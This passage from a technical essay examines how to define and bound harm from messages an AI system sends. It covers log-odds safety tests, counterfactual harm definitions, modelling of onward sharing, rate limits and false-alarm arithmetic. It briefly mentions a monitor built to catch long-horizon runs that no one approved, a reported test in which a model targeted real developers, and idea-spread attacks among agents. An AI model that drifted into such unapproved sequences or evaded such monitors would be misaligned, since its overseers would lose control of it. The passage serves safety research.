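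### A limit for the whole deployment

Many small increases can add up, so Bengio and colleagues set a separate limit, $A_{\text{safe}}$, for the whole deployment. It caps how much higher the log-odds of $H$ may be when the system runs with the test in place than when it withholds everything.

If 1,000 releases each add 0.01 to the log-odds of a harm and the effects sum, the odds grow by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. A harm with an initial probability of 1 in a million would then have a probability of about 2%, even though every release was at a tenth of the threshold. Bengio and colleagues say that designers must check or assume that the full deployment stays within $A_{\text{safe}}$, because it might not, even if each message passes the test.

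The effects of separate releases may not even add up to their combined effect. In the paper's definition, the system evaluates each release while leaving its rule for all other queries unchanged. Suppose it is about to post the summary in message B on two websites, and one copy is enough for a malicious reader. When it checks either copy, it assumes that the other will go out, so withholding the one being checked would change almost nothing. Both copies pass with a $\Delta$ near zero, although withholding both would have prevented the harm.

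An author can fix this by comparing each message with a world in which the system withholds that message and every later one. For a fixed list of $n$ messages, let $L_k$ be the log-odds of $H$ if the first $k$ go out and the system withholds the rest. The increases then add up exactly:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} (L_k - L_{k-1}) = L_n - L_0.$$

The system can subtract each increase from a budget of $A_{\text{safe}}$ and stop when the budget runs out. A budget of 0.5 allows the odds to grow by 65%, so the system could send 50 messages that add 0.01 each. If an assistant sends 500 emails a year, the same budget spread over the year would allow an average of 0.001 per email, and few forecasts are that precise.

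The budget works only for messages that one system controls. Two companies' systems could each publish the summary because each forecasts that the other will publish it anyway. Bengio and colleagues leave deployments with several interacting predictors to future work.

### What the theorem bounds

The main theorem in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* doesn't limit the harm from any particular message. It limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one whose deployment would exceed $A_{\text{safe}}$ even with the test in place:

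$$\Pr(\text{dangerous predictor}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \, R_{\text{shell}}.$$

The theorem groups predictors by their training loss, which measures how far their answers are from the ideal ones. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any such group before training, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If the share were 1 in a billion and training multiplied it by at most 1,000, the probability would be at most 1 in a million. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can directly compute either number in practice. An estimate of $R_{\text{shell}}$ could be wrong even if a search found no dangerous predictors, though finding many would show that it was too low.

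Once we assume that a finite $C_{\text{bad}}$ exists, the theorem follows from simple algebra, so the argument for safety depends on why $C_{\text{bad}}$ and $R_{\text{shell}}$ should be small. $C_{\text{bad}}$ should be small because training never rewards a predictor for what its answers cause in the world, so it does not directly favour dangerous predictors. $R_{\text{shell}}$ should be small because serious harm usually takes many coordinated errors. In the chatbot example, harming 100 users takes 100 wrong safety judgements about each user, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be $10^{-20{,}000}$.

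Bengio and colleagues offer this figure as an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. A single model's errors are unlikely to be independent. A predictor that wrongly classified lonely users as safe could make all 10,000 errors for the same reason.

The argument is also weaker for harms that take only one release, because it covers harms that require either many errors or very large ones. Publishing message B takes only one decision. If the ideal forecast for the summary were $\Delta = 0.2$, an error of just over 0.1 would let it through. A sizeable share of predictors might make such an error, and then $R_{\text{shell}}$ would not be small.

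The ideal forecast follows from the training data and some initial assumptions by Bayes' rule, so it can miss a hazard that the data don't reveal. People also have to choose $H$. Bengio and colleagues remark that choosing it well enough to withstand optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They argue that an imperfect $H$ is good enough for their purposes because it affects only the deployed test and their analysis of the system.

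They also exclude misuse by people who deliberately deploy an honest predictor to do harm. $H$ can still cover crimes committed by readers. If the predictor forecasts that a stranger will misuse message B, the test counts that forecast against releasing B. But the theorem doesn't protect against an operator who uses the predictor to find the most damaging version of the summary.

### Withholding as a baseline

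The log-odds test compares each message with the abstention baseline, which is the expected outcome if the system withheld the message. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding is the cautious option and say that cases where silence is risky need a separate analysis.

The child with the metal bowl is an example. Suppose the chance of a fire is 3% if the chatbot doesn't reply, 2.5% if it says "take a bowl", and 0.1% if it says "take a microwave-safe bowl". The careless reply passes because it is slightly better than silence, even though a much better one was available. Silence also passes, since its $\Delta$ is always zero. An author who wants the careful reply has to compare the message with the best available alternative.

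Refusing to answer can also reveal information. In the paper's definition, abstaining means returning a symbol for "no prediction", which the user might see. Suppose a user with most of the laboratory protocol asks whether a certain step is the missing one, and the chance of misuse before the question was 1 in a million. A visible refusal raises it to 4 in a million by confirming that the step matters, and a full answer would raise it to 4.2 in a million. The answer's $\Delta$ is only about 0.05, because the baseline already includes the risk added by refusing. A specification should define whether its baseline is a visible refusal or a world in which the question never reached the system.

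### Counting harms separately from benefits

In the log-odds test, the deaths a message prevents can offset the deaths it causes. Richens, Beard and Thompson show in *Counterfactual harm* (2022) why this might be a mistake. They describe a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. The second cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients survive. If $H$ is the patient's death, both treatments therefore lower its log-odds by 1.39, even though the second kills some people who would have recovered without it.

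Their definition compares each person's outcome with what would have happened to the same person under a default action, and counts only the losses. If $U$ is the person's actual utility and $U_0$ is their utility under the default, the expected harm is

$$h = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\; U_0 - U)\big].$$

With no treatment as the default and survival worth 1, the first treatment has a harm of 0. The second has a harm of 0.1, because it kills 20% of patients and half of those would have survived without treatment. A decision-maker who wants to avoid harm can subtract $\lambda h$ from the expected utility. With $\lambda = 1$, the first treatment scores 0.8 and the second 0.7.

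Public advice to take aspirin could resemble the second treatment if it saves some readers and kills others who have a bleeding disorder. The advice would pass the log-odds test if it saved more readers than it killed. An author using the definition of Richens and colleagues would count the deaths separately, but would need much more information. Both treatments have the same survival statistics, so distinguishing them requires a causal model of what would have happened to each patient. For a public post, the model would have to cover the same reader with and without the post.

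### Who was entitled to what

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of well-being instead of a default action. In their definition, an action harms somebody if two conditions hold:

1. The person's outcome has a utility below the default $d$.
2. The action, as opposed to some alternative, caused this outcome instead of a better one.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes a similar definition in its appendix. The first condition separates harming people from failing to benefit them. If Batman decides not to give Robin a set of golf clubs, Robin is worse off than he could have been, but Batman hasn't harmed him because Robin had no reason to expect the clubs. A diner in the United States who leaves no tip does harm the waiter, whose income depends on tips, but the same decision is harmless in a country where waiters don't expect them.

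The default matters for message A. If the company has hired the contractor to repair a database and promised him access, a sensible default includes receiving the password. Withholding it then harms him if he loses the job as a result, and the log-odds test can't detect that harm. A stranger has no claim to the password, so withholding it from him does no harm.

Beckers and colleagues object that if harm is measured against a default action, whoever takes that action can never cause harm. In their example, a doctor prescribes the usual drug and the patient has a rare allergic reaction, far worse than the original illness. The doctor has harmed the patient by accident, but if prescribing the usual drug is the default action, the measured harm is zero. Likewise, if the baseline is abstention, the measured harm of staying silent is always zero.

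The definition includes no general method for choosing the default, because reasonable people disagree about what others are owed. A specification author who adopts it therefore has to write down what each affected person is entitled to expect.

### Harm that passes through another person's choice

Suppose the system publishes the summary in message B, and a reader uses it to do serious damage. If the system had withheld the summary, a rival website would have published the same text the next day. Compared with withholding, publishing therefore adds almost no harm, since the reader would have obtained the text anyway. Philosophers call this preemption, because one cause acts before another can.

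Beckers and colleagues handle preemption by allowing the comparison to hold some actual facts fixed. If we hold fixed the fact that the rival didn't publish and remove the system's post, the reader never gets the summary, so the post counts as a cause of the damage. Richens and colleagues do something similar with an example in which Alice robs Bob a moment before Eve would have. The total harm of Alice's action is zero, but if we hold Eve's behaviour fixed, the direct harm of Alice's action is Bob's full loss.

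Holding other people's behaviour fixed can understate a message's harm, though. Threats after message C reach the maintainer only through readers' decisions. If we hold those decisions fixed, removing the post doesn't remove the threats, so its direct harm is only what the maintainer felt on reading it. A specification author has to count effects that pass through readers and exclude those that pass through rival publishers. The path-specific definition in *Counterfactual harm* allows this if the author says which paths count.

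| Definition | What the comparison uses | Can silence count as harm? | Is there harm if a rival would have published B a day later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds test (Bengio and colleagues) | The forecast if the system withholds | No | Almost none |
| Total harm (Richens and colleagues) | The outcome under a default action | Only if the default is to speak | Almost none |
| Path-specific harm (Richens and colleagues) | The same, with the rival's behaviour held fixed | Only if the default is to speak | Yes |
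| Causal harm (Beckers and colleagues) | A default level of well-being and an alternative action | Yes, if somebody was entitled to the message | Yes |

None of these definitions treats a free choice as breaking the chain of causes. A reader's decision is one more variable in the model, so the sender of message C can't avoid responsibility just by pointing out that readers decided for themselves. The definitions don't provide a way to divide the blame between the sender and a reader who makes a threat.

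Richens and colleagues doubt that one formula can determine which paths count. In one of their cases, Alice steals \$1 from Bob, which prevents Eve from stealing \$2. In another, Alice shoots Bob so that Eve cannot torture him to death. The two cases have the same causal model, yet most people would say that Alice harmed Bob in the first and not in the second. Publishing a censored version of the protocol to prevent a full leak could resemble either case, depending on why the system did it and how certain the leak was.

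Beckers and colleagues have a separate category for cases like this, in which an action causes harm but not *strict* harm because the alternative would have led to something worse. In their example, a self-driving car hits a safety fence and injures its passenger to avoid a worse crash. The manufacturer can say that the worse crash was the only alternative. The passenger can reply that the car should have alerted him, and if he could have steered clear, the harm was strict. With the censored protocol, the overlooked alternative might be to warn its owners about the leak.

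### Whether anyone can specify harm completely

All of these definitions leave something for people to fill in, whether it is $H$, a default or a list of paths. Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that no specification of harm can ever be complete. Let $O$ be the true classification of situations as harmful or harmless, and let $S$ be the information in the specification. Entropy measures how uncertain $O$ is, and the mutual information $I(O;S)$ measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young's theorem states that if harm is defined outside the specification, then

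$$I(O;S) < \mathrm{Entropy}(O).$$

The paper's proof sketch starts from the assumption that $O$, being external, contains information missing from the specification. Its next step is that a perfect specification would leave nothing missing, which contradicts the assumption. But the dispute is over whether something external must always contain missing information.

A small example shows that the theorem is false as stated. Suppose a company tosses a coin for each of ten employees to decide who may know the database password, and sending it to any other employee counts as harmful. The decision is external to the email assistant and has an entropy of 10 bits. If the company copies the finished list into the assistant's specification, the mutual information is also 10 bits, so the specification contains all the information about what is harmful. The inequality also fails when everybody already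 knows what is harmful, because the entropy is then zero and mutual information can't be negative.

In a later passage, Young writes the inequality with $\le$ instead of $<$. That version is true, but it holds for any two variables and allows a perfect specification.

Young's framework is still useful for describing particular gaps. When the assistant emailed the same summary to 98 people entitled to see it and two outsiders, the uncertainty about which emails were harmful was about 0.14 bits per email. A rule based only on the text can't reduce this uncertainty because the text is identical in every email. The missing input is the recipient, and once the author adds a check against the list of entitled people, no uncertainty remains.

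Other gaps would probably remain. One of Young's examples is a choice between treating one badly injured patient and treating five with moderate injuries. People disagree about which option does less harm, so there may be no single correct classification for a specification to capture. The theorem doesn't prove this, but such disagreement is a good reason to choose a narrow $H$ that most people would accept as harm.

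### Applying the test to message B

For message B, the author might define $H$ as "within five years, somebody uses the protocol to injure at least 100 people". The author has to choose the time limit and the number of victims, but people could largely agree afterwards whether $H$ had happened. The table uses invented forecasts and $\alpha = 0.1$.

| What the system would release | Chance of $H$ if it withholds, per million | Chance of $H$ if it releases, per million | $\Delta$ | Result |
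|---|---|---|---|---|
| The summary, to the twelve people on the protocol's list | 1 | 1.02 | 0.02 | Released |
| A public notice that the protocol exists | 1 | 1.05 | 0.05 | Released |
| The summary, on an open website | 1 | 5 | 1.61 | Withheld |
| The same, after another site has published it | 5 | 5.1 | 0.02 | Released |

The test permits the harmless notice, which the label rule would have blocked if the system wrote it after reading the protocol. The last row shows the baseline's weakness. Once somebody else has published the summary, every further copy looks nearly harmless. The forecasts must also include readers who receive the summary from others. If the system clipped probabilities at 1 in 100,000, every $\Delta$ in the table would be zero and all four releases would pass.

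Experts would disagree about the forecasts, as they did for the H5N1 papers. Suppose one group thinks that posting the summary on the website would raise the chance of $H$ from 1 to 1.05 in a million, and another thinks it would raise it to 5 in a million. A predictor that gave the groups equal weight would forecast about 3 in a million, so $\Delta$ would be 1.1 and the summary would stay private. Even a 2% weight on the second group would be enough to block it, so the test is cautious when experts disagree, as long as the predictor gives some weight to the more worried group.

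With these settings, the decision can depend on the difference between 1.05 and 1.11 in a million, which is too small to check against outcomes. Even a doubling would be hard to detect, because if $H$ happened on average once per million releases, about a quarter of all batches of a million would still contain two or more cases. For a protocol that already has a list of permitted readers, the label is probably the better rule, since the system can enforce it without a forecast. A label check would let through a dangerous text that a model has assembled from public papers, so the forecast is more useful there.

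## Accounting for spread from reader to reader

The forecast that an open website would raise message B's chance of misuse from 1 to 5 in a million depends on how many people read the summary. If the summary reaches a hundred times as many readers as the author expected, the forecast will be far too low. A specification for public messages therefore needs to include audience size in its state, counting readers who get the message from other readers.

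### How risk grows with the audience

The earlier calculation for threats against the maintainer also applies to any other harmful act. If each of $n$ readers independently commits one with probability $p$, the chance that at least one does is $1 - (1-p)^n$. The table uses a $p$ of one in a million.

| Readers | Chance of at least one harmful act |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
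| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% |

Every row has the same text and kind of reader. An author who accepts a 1% risk can define the unsafe set as every state with more than 10,050 readers. The margin is then 10,050 minus the number of readers so far, so it can never grow.

### When readers don't act independently

The risks from different readers may share a cause. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a summary contains a usable shortcut. If it does, each reader has a 1 in 10,000 chance of misusing it, and if it doesn't, nobody can. The average risk per reader is one in a million. If the readers' risks were independent, a million readers would give a 63% chance of at least one misuse. Here the chance is only about 1%, but if the shortcut is there, about 100 readers will misuse it. Assuming independence therefore overstates the chance of at least one misuse while understating the chance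 of many.

The audience may also select itself. If the one dangerous person in a million belongs to a specialist forum with 1,000 members, posting the text there is far riskier than showing it to 1,000 people chosen at random.

Readers also influence each other. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) measured how much this matters by running the same market several times. The 14,341 participants, mostly recruited through a website for teenagers, could play, rate and download 48 unknown songs. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly assigned the others to eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Each world's counts started at zero.

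Popular songs took a larger share of downloads in all eight worlds than among the people who chose independently. A song's success also varied more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Both effects grew in a second experiment, which ranked the songs by popularity. The best songs, as judged by the independent group, never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. The worlds had the same songs and interchangeable participants, so knowing more about either would not have removed the variation. Downloading a song is very different from threatening somebody, but if message C's readers can see how many others have already written to the maintainer, the same post could plausibly lead to very different numbers of hostile messages.

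Even when readers influence one another, the chance of at least one harmful act can't exceed the expected number of such acts. For $n$ readers, that number is $np$, where $p$ is the average probability per reader, including the influence of other readers. For 1,000 readers at one in a million, the bound is 0.1%, almost the same as the figure for independent readers. For a million readers at the same probability, it is 100%, which gives the author no information.

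### Onward sharing as a branching process

The simplest model of forwarding is a branching process, in which each reader passes the message to a random number of new readers. The average of that number is the reproduction number, $R$. Researchers conventionally picture sharing on social media this way, as Wu (2026), in *Uncovering Non-Normality in Information Flow*, observes. One initial reader leads on average to $R$ readers in the next round, $R^2$ in the one after, and so on. If $R$ is below 1, the average total, including the first reader, is

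$$1 + R + R^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-R}.$$

With $R = 0.9$, one reader leads to an average of ten readers in total, counting the first. That average rises steeply as $R$ approaches 1, reaching 20 at $R = 0.95$ and 100 at $R = 0.99$. Individual chains also vary widely. If the number of people each reader tells follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events, then with $R = 0.9$ about 41% of chains end with the first reader, and the standard deviation of the total is 30.

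When $R$ is above 1, a chain can grow without limit, but it can also die out early by chance. It dies out only if every branch the first reader starts dies out, so for Poisson sharing the probability $q$ that it dies out satisfies $q = e^{R(q-1)}$. With $R = 1.1$, $q$ is about 0.82, and the probability that chains from 100 separate readers all die out is $q^{100}$, or about 4 in a billion.

Sharing is often less even than the Poisson model assumes. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) found that a few agents did most of the spreading in simulated attacks that passed between AI assistants. Epidemiologists describe this unevenness with a dispersion parameter $k$, which is small when most carriers infect nobody and a few infect many. Estimates of $k$ for COVID-19 range from roughly 0.1 to 0.6. The table compares Poisson sharing with sharing at $k = 0.1$, with $R = 1.1$ in both cases.

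| Initial readers | All chains die out, Poisson sharing | All chains die out, $k = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 98% |
| 10 | 14% | 84% |
| 100 | 4 in a billion | 18% |

An author who knew $R$ exactly but not $k$ could therefore be badly wrong about whether a message will take off.

### Whether "R above 1" can mark an unsafe state

The braking car's margin subtracted its stopping distance from the gap ahead. A message with $R$ below 1 has something similar. Let $n$ be the number of readers so far, $x$ the number who have only just read the message and not yet shared it, and $N$ the largest audience the author accepts. The newest readers will lead on average to $xR/(1-R)$ more, so the margin is

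$$h = N - n - \frac{xR}{1-R}.$$

Suppose $N$ is 10,000 and 1,000 people have read the message, 100 of them just now. With $R = 0.9$, the author should expect another 900 readers, which leaves a margin of 8,100. As $R$ approaches 1, the expected number of further readers grows without limit, and at 1 or above no finite margin is enough. "$R$ above 1" is therefore a natural boundary in this model. The margin holds only on average, though, so the guarantee has to be stated as a probability. By Markov's inequality, the chance that the final audience is at least ten times its expected size is at most 10%.

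The boundary at $R = 1$ fails as a complete definition of the unsafe set because it ignores how many people see the message first. A post shown to a million people with $R = 0.5$ reaches two million on average, while a message given to one person with $R = 1.1$ probably dies out. Twitter data suggest that $R$ is normally well below 1. In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (2016), Martin, Hofman and colleagues found that the average cascade (a tweet and all its retweets) had a size of about 3, which their simulations reproduced with $R$ between 0.2 and 0.3. A rule against $R$ above 1 would have permitted nearly every tweet, including those from accounts with millions of followers.

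$R$ also changes as a message spreads. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, it fell below 1 as the pool of unreached agents shrank, so $R$ can look safe because the message has already reached almost everybody. A fall below 1 may not be permanent. Cheng, Adamic and colleagues (2016) found in *Do Cascades Recur?* that many large Facebook cascades went quiet and then burst out again, and that multiple copies in circulation helped start the new bursts.

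### What deletion, correction and patching can still do

Even after $R$ rises above 1, the sender or the platform can lower it by deleting the message. If deletion prevents a fraction $d$ of onward sharing, $R$ falls to $R(1-d)$, which is below 1 when $d > 1 - 1/R$. For $R = 1.1$, preventing just over 9% of sharing is enough. But the message keeps spreading for a while after $R$ falls below 1. If 10,000 people have just read it when deletion cuts $R$ to 0.9, the model predicts another 90,000 readers.

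In practice, deletion usually comes late. In *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025) collected about 513,000 records of illegal content that five large platforms removed in 2024, and simulated how such content spreads among about 10,000 accounts. In the simulation, removal within hours greatly reduced the number of people exposed. Removal after a couple of weeks, a typical delay on most of the platforms, made almost no difference. The simulation deletes a removed message from every feed at once, so it doesn't account for people who saved a copy.

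Removing a post within a day can still be too late to prevent most of its spread. *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (2023) examined Facebook posts from around the time of the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. Half of the removed posts in its baseline period were gone within about 21 hours, but the paper estimates that removals prevented only 21.2% of engagement, because most of the potential audience had already seen the posts. Platforms could delete posts faster, but Truong and colleagues warn that haste leads to more wrongful removals.

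A correction may reach few of the people who read the original message, and it may also spread less easily. Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, measured how likely AI agents are to adopt a claim depending on how many of their peers endorse it. In groups of these agents, consensus was far harder to remove than to establish. If people behave similarly, a correction to message C that reaches a few readers at a time could fail even though the original spread easily.

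Patching, such as changing the password that message A reveals, reduces the harm each reader can do but not the number of readers. Message B can't be patched, because nobody can change the biology that the protocol relies on.

### How well anyone can predict reach

A specification that limits the final audience needs a forecast of that audience's size before release. Martin and colleagues measured how good such a forecast can be, using 852 million tweets from February 2015 that linked to popular English-language websites. They trained models on three weeks of tweets and tested them on the fourth. They scored the models by $R^2$, the share of the variation in cascade size that a model accounts for, which is unrelated to the reproduction number.

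| What the model knew before the tweet went out | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| The content, including how earlier tweets of the same link had done | under 5% |
| Basic facts about the user, such as the number of followers | almost 20% |
| The above, plus topics and the user's past success | 42% |
| The same, for tweets with complete data | 48% |

The user's past success alone predicted how far a message would spread almost as well as all the predictors combined. A classifier that scores only a message's text will therefore be of very little use for predicting its spread.

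Better data might improve on 48%, so Martin and colleagues also estimated the most variation that any forecast could explain. They simulated eight billion cascades on a network of seven million accounts, where they knew the starting account and the exact $R$ of every message. When all messages had the same $R$, in the range that matched Twitter, a perfect forecaster could explain about 93% of the variation. When $R$ averaged 0.2 and varied by 15% between messages, this limit fell to 60%, because messages with a higher $R$ have larger and more erratic cascades. Errors in estimating $R$ reduced the limit similarly. An earlier simulation study, *Ex ante prediction of cascade sizes on networks of agents* (Ormerod and Evans, 2011), explained between 32% and 46% of the variation on average, depending on the type of network.

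Forecasts of spread improve once resharing has started. In *Can Cascades be Predicted?*, Cheng, Adamic and colleagues (2014) studied 150,572 Facebook photos that users had reshared at least five times. After observing the first five reshares, their model predicted whether a photo would reach ten reshares with 79.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was 78% when the model used only the timing of the reshares and 55.8% when it used only the content.

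They also compared separate uploads of the same photo. Typically one or a few spread widely and the rest hardly spread, much as the same song fared differently across the parallel music markets. Given ten uploads of one photo, the model picked the one that spread most 49.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance, relying mainly on how fast each was spreading.

These results are compatible with those of Martin and colleagues, because early success is visible and tends to bring more success. But a check before sending can't use this signal, because there are no reshares yet. Newer work hasn't removed this difficulty. *From Leakage to Fidelity* (2025), which proposes a benchmark for cascade prediction, defines the task as forecasting further growth after an initial observation period. A review, *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), describes a study of four online platforms in which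 the speed of early diffusion almost entirely determined how predictable popularity was.

### AI agents that read and repost

Some of a message's readers may now be AI agents. Moltbook, a social network for them, opened in January 2026. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) analysed more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments on the site from about 185,000 active agents, and found that many of the statistical patterns resembled those of human communities.

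Agents differ from people in one way that helps a forecaster: anyone with access to the model can ask an agent the same question hundreds of times. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, used this to predict cascades among 1,000 agents running on a small open model. They told each agent how many of the accounts it followed had shared a political post and asked whether it would share the post too. An agent that declined got another chance whenever more of its contacts shared. If $f(m)$ is the probability of sharing when $m$ contacts have done so, the probability that the agent has shared by then is

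$$F(m) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{m} \big(1 - f(i)\big).$$

With a 10% chance each time, five exposures give 41%.

On one type of random network, a post had to start with between 6% and 21% of the agents, depending on the post, to reach at least half of them. Below that tipping point, the cascade stayed small. Limiting the initial audience can therefore reduce the final audience more than proportionally, by keeping a message below its tipping point.

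Baumann and Starnini predicted these tipping points well, but only after measuring how agents' response to their contacts' sharing depended on the number of accounts they followed. When 2 of an agent's 10 contacts had shared a post, it shared at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 had, it shared between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. Predictions that used only the fraction of contacts who had shared were badly wrong, especially on networks where a few agents had very many contacts. A company that runs all the agents on an internal network could make such measurements, but when a system posts to the open internet, the models that will read the post and the accounts they follow are unknown. The agents in the experiment also had no memory, unlike many real ones.

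*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah et al., 2026) gives a rule of thumb for ideas that agents pass on in conversation. If an agent adopts the idea in a fraction $p$ of meetings, the idea tends to spread when each carrier meets more than $1/p$ others, that is, when $R$ is above 1. At 20%, that means more than five meetings. Harmful ideas spread less readily than benign ones, and a brief warning in an agent's standing instructions made the agent almost immune. Operators can therefore protect these readers if they know what to warn them about. The wording also drifted as ideas passed from agent to agent, and some ideas kept spreading after losing most of their original content, so a count of reposts could overstate how many readers received the dangerous part of a message.

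An $R$ measured in one group of agents may not apply to another. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats $R$ as a quantity to estimate for each deployment, because repeated contacts and shared causes of failure can shift the threshold.

### Limiting audience and speed

The sending system can't forecast a message's final audience well, but it controls how many recipients it sends the message to and how quickly. A limit on direct recipients is a safety property that the system can prove from its own delivery log, as long as the channel has a fixed membership or the platform enforces the limit.

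Such a rule leaves onward sharing to an explicit assumption about $R$. If the system reaches $r$ new readers an hour and people need $T$ hours to notice a problem and stop it, the expected audience, including later forwarding, stays within $N$ when

$$r \le \frac{N(1-R)}{T}.$$

With $N = 10{,}000$, $R = 0.9$ and a delay of 21 hours, the limit is about 47 readers an hour. Cutting the delay to two hours raises it to 500. *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* suggests that platforms could similarly recommend new posts more slowly and have people review those likely to go viral before many users see them.

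A speed limit suits message C because signs of trouble appear early. The system could send the post to 500 followers, wait a day and count the hostile messages before widening the audience, as in a staged release. It would also measure how fast readers were sharing the post, which is the best available predictor of further growth.

For message B, waiting helps much less. We can't tell from the number of shares whether one of the readers is dangerous, and misuse might not become visible for years, so the limit has to apply to the number of readers. Suppose each new reader adds a one-in-a-billion chance of misuse. The earlier forecast for the open website, an increase of 4 in a million, then corresponds to 4,000 readers, and 400,000 readers would add 400 in a million. Starting from a risk of 1 in a million, the log-odds threshold of 0.1 allows about 105 readers in total.

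| Assumed $R$ | Average readers per direct recipient | Direct recipients allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 105 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 52 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 5 |
| 1 or more | no finite average | none |

If $R$ is 0.5, the system can send the summary to the twelve people on the protocol's list. If $R$ is 0.9, twelve recipients are too many, even though all of them are entitled to read it, so the specification also needs a channel that makes forwarding difficult. The open website fails for every value of $R$, because any number of people can read the page directly.

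## Testing a definition against constructed and real cases

An audience limit keeps message B off the open website, but it would let the assistant email the database password to a stranger, because almost any limit allows one recipient. To find gaps like this, someone judging a definition can apply it to a collection of messages and compare the verdicts with an answer key. They should write the key first, because afterwards it is tempting to justify whatever verdict the definition gave. A second person should write another key independently. The two keys will disagree on some cases, as members of the biosecurity board disagreed about the H5N1 papers. Those cases belong in a separate group, since no definition can match both keys on them.

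### Five checks

The system has to be able to apply the definition before it sends the message. The specification writer can check this by listing every input the definition uses and crossing out those that exist only after sending. A label check passes because it needs only the item's label and the recipient's address, which are both available beforehand. A rule that counts the hostile messages the maintainer receives after message C fails because its only input doesn't exist yet. The writer can replace the count with a forecast, but the test should then use the same forecast, including its errors.

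Rewording a message without changing its meaning shouldn't change whether the definition marks it as unsafe. To test this, several people can rewrite each unsafe message in their own words. A label check does well on this test because it ignores the wording of anything the system writes from a restricted source. A text classifier will give each version a different score. The version that looks safest matters most, because a system that tries many drafts may well find it.

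A definition should also catch a secret that is split across messages. Suppose a specification requires at least 50 possible values of the four-digit code to remain, and the assistant tells a stranger the first two digits on Monday and the last two on Tuesday. Either message alone leaves 100 possible codes, so a definition that judges each message separately permits both. A definition that accounts for what the stranger already knows permits Monday's message and marks Tuesday's as unsafe. This is enough because the system can still withhold the last two digits. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar problem with a model that works on its own for long periods. Each step could look acceptable while the sequence led to an outcome that nobody would have approved. OpenAI added a monitor that reviews the whole run and can pause it.

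One way to test whether a definition responds to audience is to pair the same text with two sets of readers for whom the key gives different answers. The two audiences described earlier for message B make one such pair, and the two for message C make another. A barrier defined on the text alone fails on both pairs. Another test is to change details that shouldn't matter, such as the contractor's name, and see whether the verdict stays the same.

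A definition can catch every unsafe message by marking nearly every message unsafe, so the collection also needs many ordinary, useful messages. Most can come from the system's outbox. The author should add some that resemble the unsafe ones, such as the password sent to the contractor, a public notice that the protocol exists, and a civil post disagreeing with the maintainer.

The test cases should include some in which the assistant fails to send a message it should send. Suppose the assistant's log shows that it has emailed the password to a stranger. The assistant should warn the security officer, who can change the password, and the longer it waits, the more time the stranger has to log in. But a definition based on a record of releases counts silence as safe, because silence adds no entry to the record. It may also count the warning as unsafe, if the warning includes the password and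 the password's label doesn't list the officer. The log-odds test also counts silence as safe, but definitions based on what people need or are entitled to know can count the missing warning as unsafe.

### Why most alarms are false

Harmful messages are rare, so even an accurate test can be wrong almost every time it flags a message. Suppose a system sends 10 million messages a year, of which 100 are harmful. A test catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others.

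| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless | about 10,000 | about 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |

Only 99 of about 10,100 alarms, or 1%, are right. If a person spends three minutes on each alarm, checking them all takes about 500 hours a year. A perfect detection rate would add only one true alarm. For half of the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100,000.

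Whether 1% is good enough depends on what happens after an alarm. There are about 100 false alarms for each harmful message caught. Protecting a customer database is worth that many if the sender only has to confirm an address. But if the system deletes the message without telling anybody, 10,000 people a year don't get an answer, and some of them may have needed it urgently.

An author can raise the share of alarms that are true by testing fewer messages. Suppose 80 of the 100 harmful messages are among the 50,000 that draw on a restricted file. Testing only those 50,000 gives about 79 true alarms and 50 false ones, so 61% of the alarms are correct. But the 20 harmful messages outside that group go through untested.

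The number of false alarms also depends on how much text each verdict covers. After an incident in July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI models, searched its old test transcripts for similar behaviour. It had scanned about 40,000 transcripts containing almost four million messages, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026). At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, judging each message separately would wrongly flag about 4,000 messages, while judging each transcript once would wrongly flag about 40 transcripts, provided the test was as accurate on a long transcript as on a single message.

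Someone also has to measure the error rates. Under the 95% bound used earlier for threats, claiming at least 99% detection requires about 300 harmful messages with no misses, and claiming a false-alarm rate below 1 in 100,000 requires about 300,000 harmless messages with no false alarms. The system in the example would produce enough harmless messages in a couple of weeks but would take three years to produce 300 harmful ones. Constructed cases can make up the shortfall, although people tend to construct harms they have already thought of.

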